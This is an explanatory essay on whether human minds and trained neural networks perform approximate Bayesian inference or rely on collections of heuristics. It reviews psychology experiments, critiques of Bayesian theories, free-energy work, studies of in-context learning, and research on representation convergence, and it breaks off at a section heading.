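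People do much worse when they reason about probabilities in words and numbers. In the earlier screening example, a positive test means a 9% chance of disease, but many people would answer 90%, because they look at how often the test detects the disease and forget how rare the disease is. This error is called base-rate neglect. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), cite two studies of doctors. In a 1982 study, 95 of 100 doctors gave roughly the test's detection rate as the probability of disease. In a 2002 study, only 22% of general practitioners recruited from courses on evidence-based medicine could use the base rate and the test's accuracy to reach the right answer.

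So people seem to weigh evidence well when perceiving and moving, but badly in written problems. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) lists existing explanations: too little experience with such problems, low stakes in the laboratory, the wording of the questions, distorted ideas of value and probability, and reluctance to make the effort. Its own explanation is that people fail to allow for noise in their own thinking.

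### Errors from too few samples

Other psychologists explain both the successes and the errors by the way people approximate. Edward Vul and colleagues (2014), Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2016), and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people sample a few possibilities according to their probabilities and act on those. Using so few samples can be sensible when time is short.

If a light is red 70% of the time, many people guess red on about 70% of trials instead of every time. An agent that bases each guess on a single sample would also show this pattern, called probability matching.

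Anchoring takes one more step to explain. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An ideal reasoner would have ignored the number on the wheel, because it was irrelevant to the question.

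The sampling method that Metropolis's group invented makes a similar error if it stops too soon, because it moves in small steps from a starting point. Suppose people start at the wheel's number and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to their real best guess. After ten steps, about 35% of the distance (0.9^10) remains. The two starting points were 55 points apart, so the answers should end up about 19 points apart, close to the actual gap of 20. A sound method can therefore produce the error by stopping early, though the match does not show that people took ten steps, since that number was chosen to fit.

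If people answer from samples, a second guess should contain new information. Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asking them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guess, by about 6% when the second guess came immediately and 16% when it came three weeks later. Someone who always reported a single best estimate would have gained nothing from averaging. However, any random variation in people's answers would make the average somewhat more accurate, whether or not it came from sampling a probability distribution.

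Base-rate neglect is harder for these accounts to explain, although Sanborn and Chater include it among the errors that sampling produces. Independent samples would not make 95 doctors in 100 err in the same direction. In the screening example, a doctor who imagined one random patient with a positive result would imagine a healthy one 91% of the time. The sampler produces the doctors' error only if it starts with an ill patient who tests positive, perhaps because the question brings one to mind, and stops before it reaches the many healthy patients who also test positive. That is plausible, but the theorist must now choose a starting point as well as a number of samples. With enough choices of this kind, a sampling account could fit almost any mistake.

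### Must anything that finds the truth be Bayesian?

Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* makes an argument that, if it worked, would make experiments unnecessary. It starts from mutual information, which measures how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. Suppose a mind has no mutual information with some part of the world at first, and later has ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Yudkowsky argues that gaining those bits without evidence would violate the second law of thermodynamics, just as hot water would if it turned by itself into ice cubes and electricity. He infers that the mind must have met some evidence and processed at least part of it in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. He concludes that every part of thinking that helps to find the truth has some Bayesian structure, even if it is visible only when one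 looks at the surrounding processes too.

It is hard to deny that knowledge needs evidence, but the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because a thermometer also meets the condition. Its mercury gains mutual information with the room's temperature just by expanding, without any hypotheses or prior. If that counts as Bayesian, so does every rule of thumb that works, and the claim that intelligence is one common computation no longer rules out the view that it is many heuristics.

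The argument also does not show that the creature with the knowledge did the inference. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is the sea. Natural selection, not learning, produced this behaviour. One can describe selection as a kind of inference, with gene frequencies as probabilities and survival as evidence. But the hatchling has only a heuristic, and it crawls inland if there are street lamps behind the beach.

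In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Richard Ngo makes a different argument against using the Bayesian ideal. He borrows Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a huge lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur in the next million years. Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence without ever reasoning, and nobody would study it to learn how reasoning works.

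Ngo uses this analogy to argue that the ideal version of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself. Solomonoff's ideal agent runs every possible program, and a person who wonders why the car won't start is not doing a smaller version of that. Trying to be more like the ideal can even make people reason worse. For example, committing to a prediction before seeing the result stops people from bending their theories to fit it afterwards. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from this because it would make the same update either way.

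Yudkowsky could reply that somebody had to work out the right entries for Blockhead's table, and that the inference happened then. This seems correct, but it means that a machine can act on true beliefs without inferring anything at the time. The size of the table is a better reason to think that real minds infer. With one yes-or-no input per second, a table covering five minutes needs 2^300 rows, far too many for any brain to hold. A brain therefore has to respond to situations it has no entry for, which requires exploiting patterns. It might do this with one general method or with thousands of special ones.

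One reader of Ngo's essay aptly compared Solomonoff's agent to Carnot's heat engine, a theoretical design that sets the maximum efficiency for every real heat engine. An engineer can measure how far a diesel engine falls short of that limit, but Carnot's design does not describe what happens inside the diesel.

### A prior for every behaviour

Experiments can also fail to test the claim if the theorist may choose the prior after seeing the results. Rahnev and Denison point to a theorem in decision theory that any way of deciding is optimal under some prior, once one has fixed how the evidence arises and how bad each mistake is. In the screening example, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, so the doctor who answers 90% would be right if 47% of the people screened were ill. A theorist could therefore call this doctor an ideal reasoner by assuming that the doctor believes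 the rate is 47%.

Bowers and Davis think this happens in practice. Their best example is the finding that things seem to move more slowly when they are hard to see, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it in 2002 as ideal inference by an observer who expects most things to move slowly and relies more on that expectation, or prior, when the view is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem faster when they are hard to see. Two defenders of the Bayesian account replied that it could fit this result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

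Preferences are just as adjustable. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. One study explained jumping early as optimal for goalkeepers who want to look as though they are trying as well as to stop the ball. That may be true, but if they had waited, the same theory would have counted that as optimal too, with stopping the ball as their goal.

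A year earlier, Jones and Love had made the related complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that much of this research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and leaves out psychological and neural mechanisms. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds the view Jones and Love attacked, and that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and neural circuits.

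Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) give the fullest defence in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, from a framework, which is a way of building models. Experiments can refute a model but not a framework, and this is as true of evolution by natural selection as of Bayesian psychology. Scientists keep a framework while it leads to new predictions that succeed, and drop it when its models need constant patching. Griffiths and colleagues add that neural network models have just as many adjustable parts as Bayesian models, where those parts are easier to see.

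Griffiths and colleagues also argue that a brain can approximate inference without handling probabilities. For example, someone might simply remember past cases and rely most on those that resemble the present one. The remembered cases then act as samples from the prior, and their resemblance to the present case serves as the likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis). This method provably approximates Bayes' rule.

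In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) accept that all models are flexible. But they doubt that a model's success supports its prior, since a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well. They also suspect that the field would have caused much less excitement if its members had always said that Bayes' rule describes only the problem people solve.

Griffiths and colleagues are right about frameworks, but their defence limits how the common-computation claim can be supported. The claim is about how minds really are, and if it is only a framework, it can earn support only through its record of predictions, including the failed ones. Marcus and Davis argue in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* that researchers in this field select both the tasks they report and the models they apply to them. If so, the published successes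 are a poor guide to how often the approach works.

### Free energy

The charge of explaining everything applies with most force to the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It grew out of work on variational inference, and its central quantity is

F = Σ_H q(H) log [q(H) / P(H, E)]

where q is now the brain's current set of beliefs. This is the right-hand side of the earlier inequality for variational inference with its sign reversed, so lowering the free energy brings q closer to the correct posterior.

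Predictive coding is a theory of how a brain might do this. Higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower ones send back only their errors. The brain divides each error by the variance of its source and adjusts its estimate until the results balance. For the bar that looked 56 mm high and felt 51 mm, an estimate of 55 mm leaves an error of 1 mm for sight and an error of 4 mm in the other direction for touch. Dividing these by their variances, 1 and 4, gives 1 in each direction, so they cancel and the estimate settles at 55 mm, the same answer as before.

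Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network of this kind in 1999 and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units responded strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as certain cells in the visual cortex do. Long lines are common in such scenes, so the network can predict each part of a long line from the rest, which leaves little prediction error for these units to signal. Rao and Ballard had not designed the units to respond this way. The result supports predictive coding, but not decisively, because simple inhibition between neighbouring cells could produce the same response.

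Friston's principle is much broader. It holds that any system that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it minimised free energy, by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world so that its observations fit them. Critics asked why animals don't sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and colleagues answered that animals expect to eat, move and explore, and that a dark room would violate these expectations. But this makes every desire part of the prior, so the principle could also explain an animal that stayed in the dark, by saying that it had expected to.

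Friston accepts that no experiment can refute the principle itself, which he compares to a mathematical principle in physics, but he holds that experiments can test theories of particular mechanisms. In one such test in 2023, Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them with mixtures of two hidden signals. With training, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. A free-energy model fitted to early recordings correctly predicted how the network would later change. A failed prediction would have refuted the model of these neurons but not the principle, so the successful prediction also supports mainly the model.

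### Tests that could fail

A test of the common-computation claim has to specify the prior, the method of approximation and the amount of computation it uses before anyone looks at the behaviour, and then predict the errors as well as the successes. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum specified the prior in a 2006 study of everyday predictions. For example, they asked people to predict a film's total earnings from its earnings so far, and took the prior from records of real films. The group's typical predictions were close to ideal. But each person may have relied on only a few remembered films, because averaging the predictions of many such people can also give a near-ideal result.

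In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested whether anchoring comes from stopping a search early by separately varying the penalties for each second spent on an estimate and for errors. If it does, people should stay nearer the anchor when the time penalty is higher and move further from it when the error penalty is higher. Both predictions held in two experiments. The prediction about errors was risky because Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. But both predictions concern only the direction of the change, and a person using a crude rule of thumb might also try harder when more is at stake.

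People's errors count against the claim that minds approximate inference only if they come from a wrong strategy, rather than from the right strategy carried out imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) draws this distinction and notes that most earlier reports of suboptimal perception could not tell the two apart, including a study in which people and monkeys performed suboptimally on a fairly simple task of sorting images into categories.

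*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, published in January 2025, compared autistic and non-autistic people with an ideal observer at different levels of image contrast. Some theories hold that autistic people combine evidence with expectations differently. Both groups took the uncertainty in their senses into account, and the study found no difference in how far they fell short of the ideal. Both fell further short when the contrast was low. Noise in the senses does not explain this, because an ideal observer already allows for faint images. An account based on approximation therefore has to explain why the decisions get worse.

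*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) tries to explain why people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It proposes that the brain stores probabilities with some noise and then makes the best inference it can from the noisy record. On one set of choices between gambles, the Bayesian model produced much the same biases as two older formulas that merely describe the distortion. The paper also warns that the detailed curves for individuals probably reflect overfitting to accidents in the data. These results therefore give little reason to prefer the Bayesian explanation. A more informative test uses an experiment in which the values people saw clustered around two points, so an observer who learned this should make a new pattern of errors. The model can account for the change, but the position and width of both clusters were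 still fitted to people's answers. Taking them from the design of the experiment would have been a stricter test.

The simplest way to keep researchers from choosing a prior after seeing the results is to ask participants for their own. In a 2019 study by Jack Cao and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a man or a woman was a doctor, before and after learning that the person had performed surgery. They also estimated how likely doctors and nurses are to perform surgery. Bayes' rule then determines what each participant's second answer should be, given the others. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats the procedure with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compares 420 responses from each with those of 294 people. The "hypocrisy" is that people use their beliefs about men and women in their own judgements but criticise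 others who do the same.

Even after researchers state the priors, they can still choose an approximation to fit the data. A test across several tasks could remove that freedom. A researcher could estimate from a person's anchoring how many steps they take before stopping, then use that number to predict their errors on a different problem under the same time pressure. Success across many people and problems would be good evidence for a shared method of inference. If each problem needed a new number, a separate heuristic for each would explain the errors just as well.

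## Do trained neural networks infer, or do they collect heuristics?

Psychologists have to guess what prior a person brings to an experiment, but researchers can set a neural network's prior by choosing its training data. If they also pick problems with exact solutions, they can compare the network's probabilities with the correct ones.

### Why learning to predict should lead to Bayes' rule

Suppose a program creates a new coin for each training example. It picks the coin's chance of heads at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips the coin several times. The network receives the flips so far and outputs a probability q that the next one will be heads. It never receives the coin's true bias or a formula for estimating it. Its error is the log loss, which is −log₂ q if the coin lands heads and −log₂(1 − q) if it lands tails, so confident mistakes produce a large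 loss.

With coins of this kind, the probability of a particular sequence of n flips with h heads is h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Adding one more head to the end of the sequence and dividing the new probability by the old one gives

P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

After seven heads in ten flips, this is 8/12, or two-thirds. So in training, the flip after such a record is heads about two times in three. If the network always answers 2/3, its average loss is 0.918 bits. If it answers 70%, the proportion of heads so far, the loss is 0.922 bits, and if it answers 90%, the loss is 1.209 bits. Training lowers the average loss, so it pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. The difference between the Bayesian answer and the proportion so far matters more when there is little data. After one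 flip that lands heads, the proportion is 100%, and a network that answered 100% would have an infinite loss the first time the next flip was tails.

The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) shows that the average log loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior prediction, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. This result doesn't show that a real network can reach that minimum. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes this point and treats the question as one for experiment. The result also doesn't constrain what a network does in situations that never occur in training.

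### Small networks that match the exact answer

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested neural networks on ten prediction tasks, including coin flips, and four gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it has to weigh trying the less familiar machine against using the one that has paid better so far. The networks were LSTMs, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory. After training on 20-step episodes, they made predictions almost indistinguishable from an ideal Bayesian agent's and won about as much from the slot machines.

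Müller and colleagues used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention lets every position in the sequence draw information from other positions. Given a few points on a random smooth curve, the network predicted the curve's height elsewhere. Its estimates and error bars nearly matched the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, no exact formula existed, but the network still came closer to the correct posterior than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times as fast as one of them and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, a modern relative of Metropolis's sampling method. It was this fast because most of the computation had already been done during training.

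A network might do well on such tests by memorising its training examples. Agarwal and colleagues ruled this out by using tasks with far too many possible problems to memorise. In one task, a secret code assigns each of 20 symbols an answer from the same 20, using each answer once. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. The correct prediction divides the probability equally among the symbols that have not yet appeared as answers. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters, small by current standards, matched the correct amount of uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

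In another task, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step, a setup called a hidden Markov model. An ideal observer updates its belief about the state after every symbol, using how the state tends to change and how likely each state is to produce that symbol. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. An LSTM was off by 0.41 bits, although it did well on the secret codes.

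These problems all have a tidy structure. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a transformer's approximation got worse as the problems gained dimensions and the prior gained components. This is unsurprising, since approximating Bayesian inference is intractable in general. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match on a statistical estimation problem, but it also had to use a simple prior to calculate the exact answer.

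In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate a more ambitious target, Solomonoff's universal predictor, by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. They reported that this data helped the networks learn general prediction strategies. But nobody can measure how far the networks fell short of Solomonoff's predictor, because its exact predictions cannot be computed.

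### Beliefs inside the network

Correct answers do not show how a network arrives at them. To predict coin flips, an ideal agent needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. Mikulik and colleagues could recover the ideal agent's state and predictions from a trained network's memory, but translating the ideal agent's state into the network's was often inaccurate. They suspect that the network keeps unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states.

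However, in the gambling tasks, even untrained networks did well on part of this test, probably because a large random network retains some trace of every input. If the network's state preserves the whole history, a sufficiently flexible translator can compute the correct belief from it, whether or not the network did.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used a much less flexible translator, a linear projection of a transformer's final activations, much like the shadow an object casts on a wall. It trained the transformer on a process with three hidden states. We can draw any belief about which state the process is in as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every new symbol moves the point, and for this process the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales.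 The projection closely resembled the predicted fractal.

This is fairly strong evidence that the network had organised its activations around beliefs about the hidden state, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. But a projection shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this more directly in the secret-code task by disabling parts of their transformer. Removing any single layer increased its error more than tenfold.

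### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this as inference about what kind of text the model is continuing. To predict the next word of a biography, it helps to work out that the text is a biography. In symbols,

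P(next word | prompt) = Σ_c P(next word | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

where c runs over the possible kinds of text, which Xie and colleagues call concepts. If each example fits the right concept three times as well as a rival, four examples favour it by 81 to 1. The prompt is an odd text, because real biographies do not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more evidence about the concept than the jumps take away. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly.

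They tested the idea on an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads). Accuracy increased with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. With 64 long examples and the smallest vocabulary, a four-layer transformer got 60% and a 16-layer one got 85%. An LSTM got 96%, so the trouble LSTMs had with hidden states in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment does not show that this sort of inference generally requires attention.

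The networks could not learn from the prompt when their training text contained only one concept. A transformer also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from its training. A Bayesian agent would fail there too, because it can never come to believe a hypothesis whose prior is zero. If this account is right, learning from the prompt mostly selects among things the model already knows. That could still be powerful if the model can recombine them. Xie and colleagues suggest that it might, for instance by applying a familiar grammatical operation to unfamiliar content.

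### Tests on commercial language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained for the purpose. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models up to GPT-4, using a consequence of the coin formula called the martingale property. An agent that believes all the flips come from one fixed coin cannot shift its prediction, on average, by imagining more flips. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, the chance of heads is 2/3. If the eleventh flip is heads, the chance of heads on the twelfth rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the chance falls to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 2/3.

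Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 coin flips and had it continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian agent, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the continuations were 100 flips long, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly left it. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from the prompt is not Bayesian.

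This conclusion may be too strong. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors add up over a long continuation. A 1% chance of going wrong at each flip becomes a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 flips and a 63% chance over 100. An agent that suspected the coin was changing over time would also fail the test, however well it reasoned. The failures show that the models did not treat the data as independent draws from one fixed source, which is a narrower mistake. Falck and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coins because of their extra training to follow instructions. The argument from log loss covers only training on prediction, so it gives no reason to expect later training of another kind to keep a model's probabilities accurate.

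*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests a small transformer and five commercial models on the same task. The task uses codes that match each of 16 numbers with one of the same 16. Half the codes are random, and the other half are symmetrical, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. An ideal agent infers the type of code from the pairs it has seen. The small transformer, which has 2.8 million parameters and was trained on this task, came within 0.011 bits of the correct uncertainty. The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2024 or 2025 and whose makers have since released much stronger ones. These models became more certain as evidence accumulated, and their estimates of the type of code moved in the right direction, but their uncertainty was off by 0.55 to 1.07 bits.

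Dalal and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, since the small network had trained on exactly this task and the researchers could see only part of the commercial models' probabilities. The prompt also stated that each number had a different partner, but not that half the codes were symmetrical, so even a perfect reasoner with a different prior would have missed the target.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the right number 6% to 9% of the time, when guessing would be right about 6% of the time. But when GPT-4o predicted the next word without reasoning first, it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7% where the evidence for symmetry was strong. The step-by-step reasoning correctly ruled out repeated numbers but missed the symmetry. These results come from small samples and one wording of the prompt, but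 they suggest that a model's predictions can reflect a pattern that the model can't use in its reasoning.

### Rules for sums and a false law of gravity

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to limited patterns. It labels one neuron, for example, with both a digit pattern in the result and a range that contains the result. The method taught in schools, by contrast, works for numbers of any length, because it goes through the digits and carries.

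No such rule can do a sum by itself, but a few together can. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another answers that end in 5, and only 85 satisfies both.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then tested whether it had learned a model of the world. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have applied them when extrapolating from a small amount of new information. Its extrapolations did not follow Newton's mechanics, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions of force was nonsense.

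This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the correct underlying theory, but weaker evidence that the network had learned only a collection of special cases. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits in three compact laws decades before Newton, without a correct theory of force. A network that only has to predict positions might find equally compact rules that are no use for calculating forces. However, the paper found that models which did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained on new tasks that depend on the same underlying world, so lacking a correct theory is a practical disadvantage.

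The arithmetic result does not conflict with the evidence for inference. Ordinary sums involve no uncertainty, so the ideal answer is the correct one, and a network can reach it by combining many partial rules. In Marr's terms, the rules belong to the algorithmic level, while the matches with exact posteriors concern the computational level. The arithmetic result would conflict only with the claim that networks use one general procedure for everything, which the experiments with small networks do not show. In each experiment, the network had trained extensively on a narrow family of problems.

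### When does a network memorise?

Inference and special cases are also less distinct than they look. Suppose the training program uses only two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. After nine heads in ten flips, a network that has learned this will assign almost all the probability to the second coin and give heads about a 70% chance. A network trained on coins of every bias will give heads a 10/12, or 83%, chance. Both answers are exactly right for the data each network was trained on. But if the new coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the first network will never give heads more than a 70% chance, however many flips it is shown.

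Researchers call the first strategy memorising and the second generalising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models the choice between them as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Memorising predicts the training data better because the same tasks keep coming back, but the network has to store every task. As a simplified illustration, suppose that storing the tasks takes 100,000 more bits than the general method and saves 0.01 bits per prediction. Memorising then makes up for the extra storage after 10 million predictions. If the training data contain more tasks, there is more to store, so the general method keeps its advantage for longer.

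The same paper describes the matching behaviour in real networks. With a fixed set of tasks, a network that trains for long enough shifts from generalising to memorising, so extra training can make it worse at new tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and found that they change strategy in steps. During training, their error levelled off near the value for one pure strategy before dropping towards the value for the next.

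If this account is right, training itself resembles inference with a preference for simple explanations, as in Solomonoff's prior, and it produces general methods or special cases depending on which fit the data more simply. Whether a language model infers or relies on heuristics would then depend on the task. The same model could have a general method for copying patterns from earlier in a text, since these vary endlessly, and a set of partial rules for three-digit sums.

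### Unfamiliar inputs

A network that relies on heuristics should make errors when a problem looks different but has the same logic, because its rules respond to surface patterns. Its accuracy should also drop suddenly on problems its rules don't cover, while a network with a general procedure should lose accuracy gradually.

Agarwal and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in the hidden-state task. They trained on sequences of 20 symbols and then tested longer ones. The full transformer's error rose smoothly, from 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. Renaming the hidden states made almost no difference. A version trained without attention in its last two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, which would be hard to detect in most tests, but 1.79 bits at 50. So two networks that do well on familiar problems can have learned different things.

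Dalal and colleagues found a sharper failure. Their regular codes shift every number by the same amount around a circle of 16, so a shift of 5 takes 14 to 3. Small transformers learned to recognise these codes when given ordinary numbers, and larger ones did so more accurately. The researchers then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed the symbols' meanings in every sequence, and put a key at the start. The networks never learned to recognise the shifts in this version. The average error was 1.28 bits for a network with 2.8 million parameters and 1.17 bits for one with 316 million. Training a 25-million-parameter network for more than three times as long did not help either.

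One network learned to read the key with 100% accuracy, and others learned to add around the circle, but a network that had to do both got only 18.6% right, about three times the rate of guessing. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings throughout training, the difficulty disappeared. The networks had apparently learned addition as a set of facts about particular symbols, which they could not apply to new ones. A person who can add and has the key would find the task tedious but not hard.

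Networks had no such trouble with symmetrical codes, even when the symbols' meanings changed every time. To use the symmetry, a network only has to find the current symbol among the earlier answers and copy its partner, which attention is well suited to do.

This is one of the clearer cases where adding parameters did not produce a missing ability, so it counts against the idea that size alone is enough. It is weak evidence for a missing ingredient, because the experiment covers one type of network, one training method and models far smaller than commercial ones. Training a network to write down the decoded number before adding might solve the problem, and that would be ordinary engineering.

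## Do different intelligent systems arrive at the same representations and abilities?

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for photographs or novels, but researchers can compare systems with one another. If all agents approximate one computation, systems that differ in design and training should become more alike as they improve.

### What counts as near

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking whether the networks treat the same things as similar. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because they differ in length and each network orders its numbers arbitrarily.

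In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten closest images in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

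Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: few representations work for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They expect networks to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. But the most similar pair of language and vision models scored only 0.16 out of 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

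### Three re-analyses and a partial rescue

Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and long lists can look related by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best match found. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images and measuring how much similarity remained. On a measure called CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of how many nearest neighbours the models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better models increasingly match in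 which things they place close together, but there is little evidence that they match in how close they place them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. They joined all the items in each representation using the links that had the shortest total length, and better models had more of these links in common. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the links to match.

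Comparing ten neighbours among a thousand images is also a crude test. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched up to 15 million images and captions, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection, the similarity between vision and language models held steady. Their representations are therefore similar for broad categories but not for fine detail.

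Most of the captions don't mention the car's pose, but missing detail doesn't seem to fully explain the low similarity. When Koepke and colleagues used longer descriptions, the similarity stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the level for two models of the same kind. When they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend.

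In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered part of that trend by replacing the noisy Wikipedia captions with careful descriptions. Across 21 language models, resemblance to a vision model then correlated at 0.66 with scores on a broad exam, but not significantly with scores in school mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like. The highest similarity scores between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 within one medium. However, the study again used about a thousand images, so it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

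### Do similar representations do similar work?

Two networks could represent the world in the same way but use those representations differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the change to a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These changes mostly matched between vision and language models after a rotation. The researchers then took the change for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal state for part of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text. That model named a different object in that part of the image. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the intervention changed the output. But the second model had also learned from text, so the two models were not trained on entirely different kinds of data.

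Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found less agreement in reasoning. They gave language models 800 problems and compared the models' representations using CKA. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If networks were converging on the truth, they should be more alike on the problems they solve, but this was true only in mathematics. CKA is the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, but the overlap of neighbours showed the same overall pattern. Untrained networks were also more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so high similarity on this measure need not come from learning.

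### Predicting brain activity

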